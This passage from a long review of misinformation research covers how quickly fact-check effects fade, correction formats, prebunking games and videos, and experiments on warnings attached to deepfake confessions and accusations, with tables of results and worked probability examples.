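| Coppock and colleagues, corrected figures | More than two weeks | 34%, not distinguishable from zero |
| *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* | Two weeks | 40% |
| *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* | Two weeks | 39% |
| Carey and colleagues | Next survey, some weeks later | Nothing detectable |

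Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, studied how the effects of fact-checks fade, in two experiments with 6,983 people. In the first, American adults read claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, along with PolitiFact's verdicts, and rated the claims immediately and two weeks later. Most of the improvement in their ratings had disappeared after two weeks. The researchers also looked for "belief echoes", attitudes that remain after people stop believing the false claim that caused them, and found no lasting ones.

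The second experiment used two misleading claims, that Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police. Chae and colleagues randomly varied how long people waited before the follow-up, so differences between early and late answers could not come from differences between people who respond promptly and people who respond late. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the corrections' effect weakened after about five to seven days. Participants who also received "accuracy reminders", short prompts to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, tended to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

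The reminders worked without repeating the full fact-check, which suggests that participants had not lost the information. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) explains that the truth had merely stopped being "top of mind". This fits the retrieval account of continued influence better than the idea that people never accepted the correction.

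Carey and colleagues found less benefit from repetition. They gave some people the same fact-checks in two successive surveys, and the second round worked no better than a first one. The original effect had worn off by the second survey, and the second effect also wore off in the American sample, which had a later survey. Perhaps a prompt has to arrive while the correction is still fairly recent, but neither team tested that directly.

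### Format, timing and video

Some researchers recommend starting a correction with the myth, others recommend starting with the fact, and others recommend leaving the myth out to avoid making it familiar. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared these options in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science and a correction in one of the three formats. Their overall views on climate were equally accurate whichever format they read. The only difference was that people who read the myth first estimated the scientific consensus on human-caused warming at 77%, compared with 88% or 89% in the other groups. In the second experiment, with 1,002 students on an online climate course, the order of the videos made no difference. In the third, with 99 people,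 every format reduced belief in myths about alcohol, animals, hypnotism, the brain and flu by a similar amount.

The fourth experiment repeated the third with 197 students and a delay of one or three weeks. Every format still worked after three weeks, although belief in the myths had risen somewhat since the first week. Starting with the myth had a modest advantage over starting with the fact. The corrections lasted longer than most political fact-checks, perhaps because few people keep hearing in the following weeks that alcohol improves sleep, while campaigns keep repeating their claims.

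Students who saw one format, which presented only refuted myths on a topic, gave other, true statements about it lower ratings than if they had read nothing. This reduces the benefit to *discernment*, the difference between belief in true items and in false ones. Carey and colleagues found almost no such harm to true beliefs about COVID-19, so the problem may be limited to closely related statements that people judge together.

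The timing of a verdict also matters. Psychologists found that "true" and "false" tags on news headlines worked better immediately after people read the headline than before or during reading, even when the headline suited the reader's politics. But a long delay may weaken a fact-check. The false items in the 2020 trial had been online for 13 days on average when participants saw them. The fact-checks still worked, but earlier exposure to the items may be why some Republicans were harder to persuade. Baird and colleagues conclude that debunking works best when it is explanatory, timely and from a trusted source.

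Most of these corrections were text. Göbel, Huff and colleagues, in *Identifying the Cognitive and Affective Dynamics of Correcting Climate Misinformation*, showed 879 people a short AI-generated video with the false claim that volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than humans do. In preliminary results, corrections reduced reliance on the claim by 0.83 standard deviations. Corrections that also gave the true cause worked better than plain denials. Adding visual cues that made these corrections easier to follow may have helped further, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.093).

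This is encouraging for corrections on video platforms, but we can infer little from it about forged evidence. Emissions data can settle whether volcanoes emit more than humans, even if the footage is fake. But a fake recording of a politician taking a bribe may be the only reason to believe the bribe happened.

### What the trials take for granted

In all of these trials, researchers count a move towards the fact-checker's verdict as a gain in accuracy. That is reasonable when the verdict is right, but the trials measure persuasion, and a wrong verdict might persuade people just as well. Carey and colleagues encountered a related problem with a fact-check that rejected the theory that China had created the COVID-19 virus as a weapon. It also seems to have made people doubt a different claim, that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory and the government covered this up. Most experts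 rejected the laboratory claim when the researchers designed the study, but later reports made it more plausible, and the question was unresolved when the paper came out.

If readers trust right and wrong verdicts equally, the average gain is 10.5 points times the difference between the shares of right and wrong verdicts. Checkers who are right 90% of the time would move people 8.4 points towards the truth, and checkers who are right 70% of the time only 4.2. Cheap forgery could make checkers wrong more often by giving them more convincing false evidence to assess. Fact-checks would still reduce belief, but some of the beliefs they reduced would be true.

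The trials also show people genuine fact-checks, often under a well-known name, though the name may contribute less than one would expect. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom false Facebook posts above a short correcting comment. The comments reduced belief by 1% to 11%, often not significantly, and adding a preview of a fact-check from an outlet such as the BBC or Reuters made no significant difference. *Processing political misinformation* also reports that the source of an explanation mattered less than the researchers had expected.

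So corrections might keep much of their effect without a trusted label, as long as readers can judge the explanation for themselves. They can judge an explanation of how alcohol disturbs sleep, for example. When a fact-check instead reports that a laboratory found signs of editing in a bank record, readers can't judge the finding themselves, and the checker's reputation probably matters more. None of these experiments tested that kind of correction.

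Finally, participants nearly always read the fact-check last. Nyhan and colleagues' study of Trump's convention speech was an exception. Some participants read a fact-check based on FBI crime figures and then a reply from Paul Manafort, Trump's campaign chairman, who questioned the figures. In one version he also said that the FBI could not be trusted because it had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton. Reason reports that among people who read Manafort's comments, the fact-check still lowered the perceived level of crime from 4.17 to 3.62 for Trump supporters and from 3.3 to 2.9 for Clinton supporters.

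This is good evidence that a correction can still work despite a denial and an attack on its source, even in the middle of a campaign. But Manafort produced no rival statistics, leaked memo or recording. An opponent who can forge such evidence for free could keep adding more as the fact-check's effect fades.

In the 2020 trial, people who had just seen a fact-check believed the false claim about 6 points less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the fact-check. A week later, the difference was about 3 points. As a rough estimate, if a new false item on the same subject then raised belief by 4.3 points, as the first one did, the fact-checked group would believe the claim about 1 point more than the other group.

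## Prebunking: games, short videos and general warnings

Fact-checks reach people after the false claim does, and much of their effect fades within weeks. Prebunking is meant to prepare people beforehand. Most research on it concerns inoculation, which was first used to protect beliefs from attack and later to teach people to recognise misinformation.

### How inoculation works

The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025) traces it to his work with college students on "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost everyone in a society holds, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth regularly. Because hardly anyone argues against brushing, few people have a defence ready, and a first serious attack can be surprisingly persuasive. McGuire compared such beliefs to a body that has never been exposed to a virus.

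*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) describes how to inoculate people against misleading arguments. The procedure starts with a warning that somebody may try to change their minds, which should make them feel that a belief is under threat and motivate them to defend it. They then see a weak version of the attack together with a refutation, which gives them counterarguments to use when the real attack comes. Reading counterarguments works about as well as writing them, and the protection can extend to arguments that the refutation didn't mention.

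None of these steps requires the belief to be true, so a company could use them to protect its customers' faith in a useless medicine. When researchers applied the theory to misinformation, they therefore had to judge success by whether people got better at telling true claims from false ones, not just by whether they kept their beliefs.

Modern prebunking can target a specific claim or a manipulation technique. In the bakery example, the chat group's moderator warned members about the technique of using pictures taken from elsewhere. That warning also applies to unforeseen rumours that use such pictures. A warning about a specific rumour, with the latest inspection result attached, would work only if she guessed the rumour correctly. Games, videos and short texts can teach these lessons, and conversations with AI chatbots may have a similar effect on how people judge later events.

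### Prebunking election rumours

The claim-specific approach suits election fraud because the accusations are predictable. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested it in three experiments in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*. The first involved roughly 3,760 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read a warning about false claims and then an explanation of how officials keep elections secure. Another read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud. A third read something unrelated.

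In the third group, 71.8% said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4% after the prebunking and 76.1% after the Republican statements. Among Republicans, the figures were 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%, respectively. In follow-up surveys over the next few months, the effects of the Republican statements were mostly undetectable. The prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud but not others.

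The second experiment took place in Brazil in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress. It had 2,949 participants, according to the science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Prebunking raised the share who were confident in the 2022 election from 56.6% to 63.4%, and reduced the share who tended to accept false claims about it from 29.4% to 23.6%. Statements that came mostly from Bolsonaro's allies raised confidence as much, but reduced the share who tended to accept false claims only to 27.3%.

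The third experiment, with 2,030 Americans, tested whether the warning matters. Belief in false statements about elections was 19.5% among people who read something unrelated, 12.3% among those who read the warning and the security facts, and 10.6% among those who read the facts alone. The facts alone had a detectable effect on five of six measures of confidence and suspected fraud, while the facts with the warning had no detectable effect on any. The two versions differed detectably on only one of the six, so this is weak evidence that the warning did harm and better evidence that it was unnecessary.

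That is a problem for inoculation theory, in which a sense of threat is essential. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, suggests in the Lucy Family Institute's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that in a polarised setting, people warned that someone may mislead them "can become more skeptical of the message itself". The version that worked was close to an ordinary fact-check delivered early, though most participants had already been hearing about election fraud for years.

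### Games and videos that teach techniques

*Bad News*, a free browser game, is the best-known tool for training people to recognize manipulation techniques. Players try to build a following by spreading misinformation, and the game rewards them for using six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Over a million people have played it.

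In the first evaluation, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of tweet-like headlines before and after the game. They trusted the fake ones less afterwards, but the study had no comparison group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) added one in *Good News about Bad News*. Their 196 participants judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. Those who played *Bad News* improved more at spotting the techniques and became more confident in their judgements. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) note in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that such effects can last up to 13 weeks if players get regular reminders.

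Watching a short video takes much less effort than playing a game. In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five videos on manipulation techniques: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. They ran six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. In the six experiments, the videos improved recognition of the techniques by 0.50 standard deviations on average, with smaller effects on judgements of whether content was trustworthy.

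Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested videos about scapegoating, personal attacks and taking information out of context. The videos came from a larger campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The 19,735 participants, all aged 45 or older, watched either one of these videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, then rated how manipulative various posts were.

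The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the 50-second videos worked more consistently than the 20-second ones. The smallest effect is hard to notice in practice. On a seven-point scale, the control group, which watched a video of Messi, rated scapegoating posts 0.63 points more manipulative than neutral posts. The 50-second scapegoating video widened that gap by roughly 0.16 points when participants rated the posts minutes later. On YouTube, Google's surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%.

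### Better judgement or more suspicion

Teaching people to distrust fake headlines may make them distrust all headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argue in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, have this effect. They reanalysed five earlier studies with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer one way.

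Suppose a reader sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. She accepts 80 of the true headlines, a *hit rate* of 0.80, and 40 of the false ones, a *false-alarm rate* of 0.40. The standard measure of discernment is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. The table shows two ways in which a game might change her answers.

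| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80 | 40 | 1.09 |
| More suspicious | 60 | 20 | 1.09 |
| More discerning | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |

Both changes halve her belief in false headlines, so testing only false headlines would not distinguish them. Suppose also that 95 of every 100 headlines she sees are true. Before the game, she makes 21 mistakes per 100 headlines. Afterward, she makes 20 if she has become more discerning, but 39 if she has only become more suspicious.

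Subtracting belief in false headlines from belief in true ones only partly solves the problem. A very trusting reader with the same d′ might accept 95 of the true headlines and 71 of the false ones, a difference of 24. If this reader grew more suspicious and accepted 80 true headlines and 40 false ones, the difference would rise to 40 with no gain in d′. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore treated every point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off between "true" and "false" and compared hits with false alarms at each one. The resulting score is the chance that a person rates a random true headline above a random false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment.

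When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) collects the trials of *Bad News* that researchers have analysed this way. Some of these trials found better discernment, including one in India by Iyengar and colleagues, one in Swedish schools by Axelsson and colleagues, and one by Leder and colleagues that added practice with feedback. Changes in the table are in standard deviations.

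| Trial of *Bad News* | Participants | Gain in discernment | Rise in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | About 14,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues | About 200 | None detectable | 0.47 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Axelsson and colleagues | 516 | 0.06 | Not available |
| Leder and colleagues, game only | 2,558 in both groups | None detectable | 0.35 |
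| Leder and colleagues, game and feedback | 2,558 in both groups | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | None detectable | None detectable |

The gain in the first evaluation is hard to interpret because its true headlines had been widely reported, and players already rated them near the top of the scale before the game. The large Indian effect looks doubtful too. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and varied the order, discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. But even the participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so the order alone does not explain the difference between the two studies. Each test had only two true headlines, so none of these results is very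 secure.

The main reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It also used signal detection, and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes its conclusion that inoculation can spread "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust". An earlier pooled analysis by Lu and colleagues put the average gain in discernment at 0.20 standard deviations.

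Part of the disagreement arises because the critics looked at two games, while the pooled analyses cover a wider range of studies. The reply is convincing for videos. In the European trial, the 50-second scapegoating video made people rate scapegoating posts as more manipulative and left their ratings of neutral posts almost unchanged. The conflict over games remains. Pooling can reveal gains too small for single trials to detect, but those gains are still small. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since Sander van der Linden, an author of the pooled analysis, helped to develop *Bad News*, and the critics are developing a rival kind of training.

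General warnings, which tell people that misinformation exists but not how to recognise it, have a worse record. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which such a warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier studies that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content. One such warning made people doubt a real video. Other interventions can have the same side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports that five of six strategies reduced false beliefs in the United States, but at least three also made people more doubtful of true statements.

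The side effect is avoidable, though. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false arguments for delaying climate action and had no meaningful effect on how they judged true statements.

### Adding a correction afterwards

Prebunking might work better when combined with a correction if it gives people a reason to take corrections seriously. Buczel and colleagues tested this with 137 people in Poland, mostly students, who read short stories similar to the warehouse fire story. Half were inoculated first. They read a warning about the continued-influence effect, then a story about a supposedly dangerous food additive that turned out to be safe. After rating how strongly they believed the additive was dangerous, they learned how much the false story had influenced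 them and why such stories work.

The corrections came from three kinds of source. In a story about a footballer and a doping scandal, for example, the director of an anti-doping committee, the footballer's manager, or a popular commentator cleared him. The manager would know the truth but had a reason to lie, and the commentator was honest but had no inside knowledge.

Without the inoculation, all three corrections reduced reliance on the false claim but none eliminated it, and the source of the correction made no detectable difference. After the inoculation, people who read the director's correction mentioned the claim about as rarely as people who had never read the claim, while the manager's correction had no detectable effect. The inoculation seems to have made people consider who was making the correction, as a careful reasoner would. But the study was too small to detect modest effects,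 so the claim may still have had some influence on people who read the director's correction.

A second study used fabricated evidence. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed Americans a misleading article written by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, with 603 people, some participants saw ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, while others read a longer passage about AI errors before the article. The passage lowered their trust in AI-written information, but neither warning reduced the article's influence on participants' economic views.

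The second experiment had 620 participants and used an article with evidence invented by ChatGPT. One statement claimed that a "Professor Michael Roberts" had shown, at a conference that does not exist, that tax incentives had raised innovation by 30%. Some participants read a 301-word passage before the article, explaining that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and experts. Others read a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading, and it summarised the case against the theory. A third group read both the passage and the correction.

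The passage alone had no statistically detectable effect. The correction alone reduced the article's influence, and people who received both had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the article. Spearing and colleagues say the combination eliminated the influence, which slightly overstates the result. Their test statistics imply that the passage removed about 30% of the influence, the correction 43% and the two together 76%. The remaining quarter was too small to detect with about 100 people per group. Since the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, there is little sign that either measure made the other more effective.

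### Forged records and calm language

Training people to spot manipulation techniques has a weakness when forgery is free, because forged evidence can avoid those techniques. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden explain that researchers chose the test posts mainly because they used a manipulation technique, not because they were false. In the European trial, a typical scapegoating post blamed teenagers' online shopping addiction for failing local businesses, while its neutral counterpart gave a percentage of Americans with a shopping addiction. An invented percentage would look like the neutral post, and a forged bank record needs no emotive language or false dilemmas.

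The training could even help forgers. Suppose 60% of false reports use emotive language and only 20% of true ones do. A calm tone is then twice as likely in a true report as in a false one. A reader who thinks there is a 12% chance that a politician took a bribe, and who treats the calm tone of a forged record as evidence, would raise that estimate to about 21%. Using tone to judge truth works for ordinary rumours, but not for documents forged by people who know that readers do this.

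Some techniques do involve evidence. *Bad News* covers impersonation, and one of the European videos covers real material used out of context, such as an old photograph of another bakery's bread. Practice with feedback may also help. Seabrooke and colleagues report that it made people much better at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, though newer image generators may not leave the same clues.

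Learning facts in advance also helps against forgeries, because it makes the false claim less plausible. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that officials rigged a local count, and learning how they check it lowers that to 5%. A convincing internal memo about the plot then appears, and she trusts it as much as the bank record deserved when forgery was costly. Her belief rises to 72%, compared with 85% if she hadn't learned the facts. Knowing that anyone can forge a memo would protect her much more, because her belief would rise to only about 12% even without those facts.

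If easier forgery makes fakes more common, general suspicion will also do less harm. The more suspicious reader in the headline example made almost twice as many mistakes when 95% of the headlines were true. If only half were true, she would make 30 mistakes per 100 headlines with or without the extra suspicion, and if most were false, the suspicion would help. Most anonymous leaked documents may come to be false, but this is very unlikely for news in general. A single warning about both would therefore be too weak for leaked documents or too strong for news.

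Training people to check sources avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on what the forgery looks like. It helps most when people can contact the issuer named in a document or search for the original of a photograph. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested such training in 2022 with 499 American high-school students. Six lessons on leaving a website to see what others say about it improved the students' judgement of online sources. Baird and colleagues add that media literacy is slow to build and does not reach everyone.

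In experiments that Aslett and colleagues published in 2024, people who searched online to check recent false news stories became more likely to believe them, partly because the results included other unreliable pages. Neither team tested forged records. Someone who can forge a document for free can also forge web pages that seem to confirm it.

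## Deepfake confessions and accusations shown with a warning

A video of a man confessing to a crime looks like strong evidence, unlike the bare claims in most experiments on corrections. But if somebody made the video with AI, it is worthless as evidence, and viewers who know it is fake should judge the man roughly as they would have without it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether viewers do.

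### A bribe confession in a bar

In the first two experiments, American participants read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official, and then watched a 60-second video of him. Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a man in a suit holding a glass of wine, apparently filmed in secret by someone sitting opposite him. He says that he "took the money", goes quiet while somebody walks past with a beer, and adds that the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

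The researchers made three versions of the video. One was a genuine recording of an actor. The deepfake used the same script, but software replaced the actor's face with another man's. In the control video, slot machine noise covered the incriminating words in the genuine recording, so viewers' responses show what people think of Carter when they haven't heard him confess.

Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that only asked them to be aware that deepfake videos exist. Both warnings came with a short definition of a deepfake. After the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answer in their own words. The midpoint, "impossible to say", was the sensible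 answer for someone with no evidence either way.

The first experiment compared 75 people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning with 100 people who saw the control video. The average guilt rating was 0.87 among the warned viewers and −0.40 among the controls. Of the warned viewers, 53.3% judged Carter guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason, compared with 12.0% of the controls. Only 13.3% of the warned viewers gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say". The warned viewers also considered Carter less suitable for public office than the controls did.

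The second experiment added both warnings to the deepfake and to the genuine recording. The last column of the table shows how strongly people believed the video was a deepfake, also on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video | Belief that the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | −0.29 | 10.4% | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% | 0.27 |
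| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 62.5% | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.88 |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 89.7% | 0.33 |
| Genuine | Generic | 1.49 | 82.1% | −0.18 |
| Genuine | Specific | 1.29 | 65.8% | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as convincing as the genuine recording. The specific warning lowered the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.62, which is 63% of the way back to the control group's rating. Kan, Ecker and their colleagues tested corrections of bare claims, which removed between 58% and 98% of a claim's influence by the same measure. The comparison is loose because the stories and scales were different, but it gives little reason to think that fake video is unusually resistant to correction.

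The generic warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, even though it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. With about 40 people per group, the experiment was too small to show which warning lowered the rating more. The specific warning's effect could be up to 0.5 standard deviations larger than the generic one's, or up to 0.4 smaller.

### What the warnings did to the genuine recording

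The generic warning also lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. This may be reasonable, since viewers who can't tell a genuine recording from a fake have to trust both less. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings about deepfakes.

Some participants saw the genuine recording with the specific warning, which in their case was false. They leaned towards thinking it was fake, and 65.8% judged Carter guilty because of it, compared with 89.7% of those who saw it without a warning. A guilty politician might get the same result by calling a genuine recording a deepfake. The effect of a false label may also last. In an experiment with 788 people, Marquart found that calling an authentic video misinformation or disinformation lowered its credibility for three days, even when the accusation came some time after the video.

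People who saw the deepfake after the specific warning and concluded that it was fake mostly cited something in the video, such as a visual defect. In the second experiment, 71% did so, and only 43% mentioned the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky think this may reflect distrust of the warning. Another possibility is that the warning made people look for defects, or imagine them, since viewers who received no warning found the deepfake no more suspicious than the genuine recording.

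### The vegan influencer

The third experiment, in September 2024, used a newer technology and a milder offence. Participants from the United Kingdom watched a two-minute video in which Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, apologised to her followers because somebody had seen her eating a burger. In the genuine version, an actress performed the script. For the deepfake, the researchers trained an AI tool on a three-minute video of the same actress telling an unrelated story and used it to generate the whole performance.

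Among people who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of those given no warning believed the burger story because of the video, compared with 56.0% of those given the specific warning. This experiment had no control video, so Clark and Lewandowsky compared the warned viewers' average rating of 1.04 with the midpoint of the scale. This comparison is weaker than the one in the bribery experiments, because people may find it quite plausible that a vegan influencer once ate a burger and might have rated the story above the midpoint without seeing any confession.

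This time, the false label on the genuine video had no detectable effect on belief in the burger story or on suspicion that the video was fake. Perhaps it is harder to make people doubt a clear recording of someone speaking into the camera than footage that seems to have been shot secretly in a bar.

### A false witness to a hit-and-run

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested an accusation instead of a confession. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the United Kingdom read a briefing about a hit-and-run that left a woman with fractured ribs and a head injury. The people quoted in it included a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained that the road was dangerous and said the driver would be caught.

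A control group read only the briefing. Everyone else read it and then watched an AI-made clip, supposedly from a local podcast, in which a woman said she had seen the driver "clear as day" and that it was Whittaker. Half of these viewers first read a warning that somebody had flagged the video as a deepfake, so its content was "likely to be false".

In the first experiment, the warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.76 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistics. Warned viewers still thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty than the control group did. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which combined rating scales with written summaries of the incident. A summary that said an unconfirmed claim blamed a local politician scored halfway towards full belief, while one that did not mention Whittaker scored zero. A viewer who reported the accusation but doubted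 it therefore scored higher than a control reader who had never heard of it. But Spearing and colleagues got similar results from the ratings alone, and they dropped the summaries from the second experiment.

The first experiment also tried to make the witness less credible by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, because earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. But viewers found the Indian-accented version slightly more reliable and less likely to be fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners are better at hearing the flaws of an artificial voice in a familiar accent. Because the accent did not really undermine the witness's credibility, the second experiment is the better test.

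In that experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers who heard the unflattering introduction gave lower guilt ratings, but the introduction did not make the warning more effective. Judging from the test statistics, the warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.73 standard deviations for the doctor and only 0.27 for the socialite. People who received both the warning and the unflattering introduction still gave guilt ratings about one standard deviation above the control group's. Spearing and colleagues estimate that the two together removed about half of the deepfake's effect.

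This is partly what one would expect from people who reason well. If the video is fake, the woman never accused anyone, so her fraud convictions are irrelevant. An attack on her character can matter only to viewers who think the video may be genuine. The introduction still affected warned viewers, which suggests that many of them treated her words as possible testimony.

The warning also made people doubt the voiceover, especially when the voiceover praised the witness. The warning may have had more effect on the doctor's version because it cancelled some of the praise. No group heard a neutral introduction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the praise from that of the attack.

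Spearing and colleagues attribute the remaining influence to a gap in the situation model. Readers want to know who drove the car, and only the fake witness gives an answer. That would also explain why, in other experiments, people's impressions of an accused person recovered once the accusation was retracted, since those experiments contained no unsolved crime. But the explanation fits John Carter's confession less well, because nobody mentions any missing money until he confesses to taking it.

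### Did viewers believe a confession they knew was fake?

Clark and Lewandowsky's most surprising claim is that the deepfake influenced even people who accepted that it was fake. About half of them judged the person guilty because of the video. The paper's published counts can also be used to calculate how many of the other warned viewers did so. The table includes only people who saw a deepfake after a warning.

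| Experiment | Thought the video was fake and still relied on it | Did not think it was fake and relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, bribe | 28 of 52 (54%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |
| 2, bribe, either warning | 21 of 47 (45%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| 3, burger | 15 of 30 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

In the first experiment, it made no difference whether people thought the video was fake. This is strange if they were using the video as evidence, because people should give much less weight to evidence they think is fake. The other two experiments show a difference in the expected direction, although the numbers are small.

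One possible reason is that the people counted as thinking the video was fake include those who answered only "maybe yes". Suppose a viewer considers the video 60% likely to be fake. She thinks Carter is 40% likely to be guilty if it is fake and 95% likely if it is genuine. Her belief in his guilt should then be 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 95% = 62%, well above 40%. Some of the leftover influence probably comes from people like her who reasonably doubt the label.

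Other participants may have treated the clip as part of a story. John Carter doesn't exist outside the experiment, so a participant who has to say whether he is guilty has almost no other information to use. Clark and Lewandowsky call this problem "nested fiction": an invented person appears in a video that is fake even within the invented scenario. They acknowledge that they can't rule out some participants' inattention to this structure as part of the explanation.

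They reply that people readily judge the guilt of characters in films, and that few viewers would acquit a character just because the film is fiction. They also note that participants' written explanations discussed the evidence and how far to trust it, and that none mentioned confusion about what was fictional.

The written explanations are useful evidence, but the comparison with films seems to support the opposing view. Audiences accept a confession in a film because the film determines what is true in its story. If participants watched Carter the same way, "he admitted it" is a sensible answer about the story and doesn't show that they would convict a real official based on a fake video. People can also read a scene as fiction without being confused or saying that they are doing so.

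Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign in the written answers that participants ignored the warning because they suspected the experimenters of trying to trick them. They excluded anyone who couldn't say where Carter had hidden the money, which would remove people who stopped listening because of the warning. These exclusions probably had little effect on the results, because the second experiment had about as many people left in the warned groups as in the others.

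### What the warnings left open

The label on the bribery video is an undercutting correction, so a warned viewer can accept it and still think that Carter might have taken a bribe. But this can't fully explain why warned viewers gave clearly higher ratings than control viewers, who also had no evidence about the bribe.

Viewers might also infer from the fake that its maker knew about a real bribe. The hit-and-run experiments reduce this problem because their warning described the content as "likely to be false." Some influence remained, although that wording does not rule out a genuine witness.

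All of these warnings came before the video. That should help viewers, because someone who knows from the start that a confession is fake never has to revise what they believe happened. But "true" and "false" tags on news headlines worked better when shown immediately after people read the headline than when shown before. The warnings about Whittaker also appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while labels on social media are often small and easy to miss.

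Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that laws requiring labels on deepfakes are not enough and that regulators should consider having such videos removed or banned. Their results support the view that a labeled deepfake still has some influence, but they don't show how much would remain if the accused person were real and a newspaper then investigated the accusation.

### Real politicians and journalistic fact-checks

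In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested fake videos of real politicians and had some participants read a fact-check immediately afterwards. The study took place in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults (Petrova, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026). Americans saw Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and Dutch participants saw the moderate politician Sybrand Buma appear to give an extreme speech against immigration.

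Most viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. The fact-check made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. A media-literacy warning before the videos had almost no effect. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

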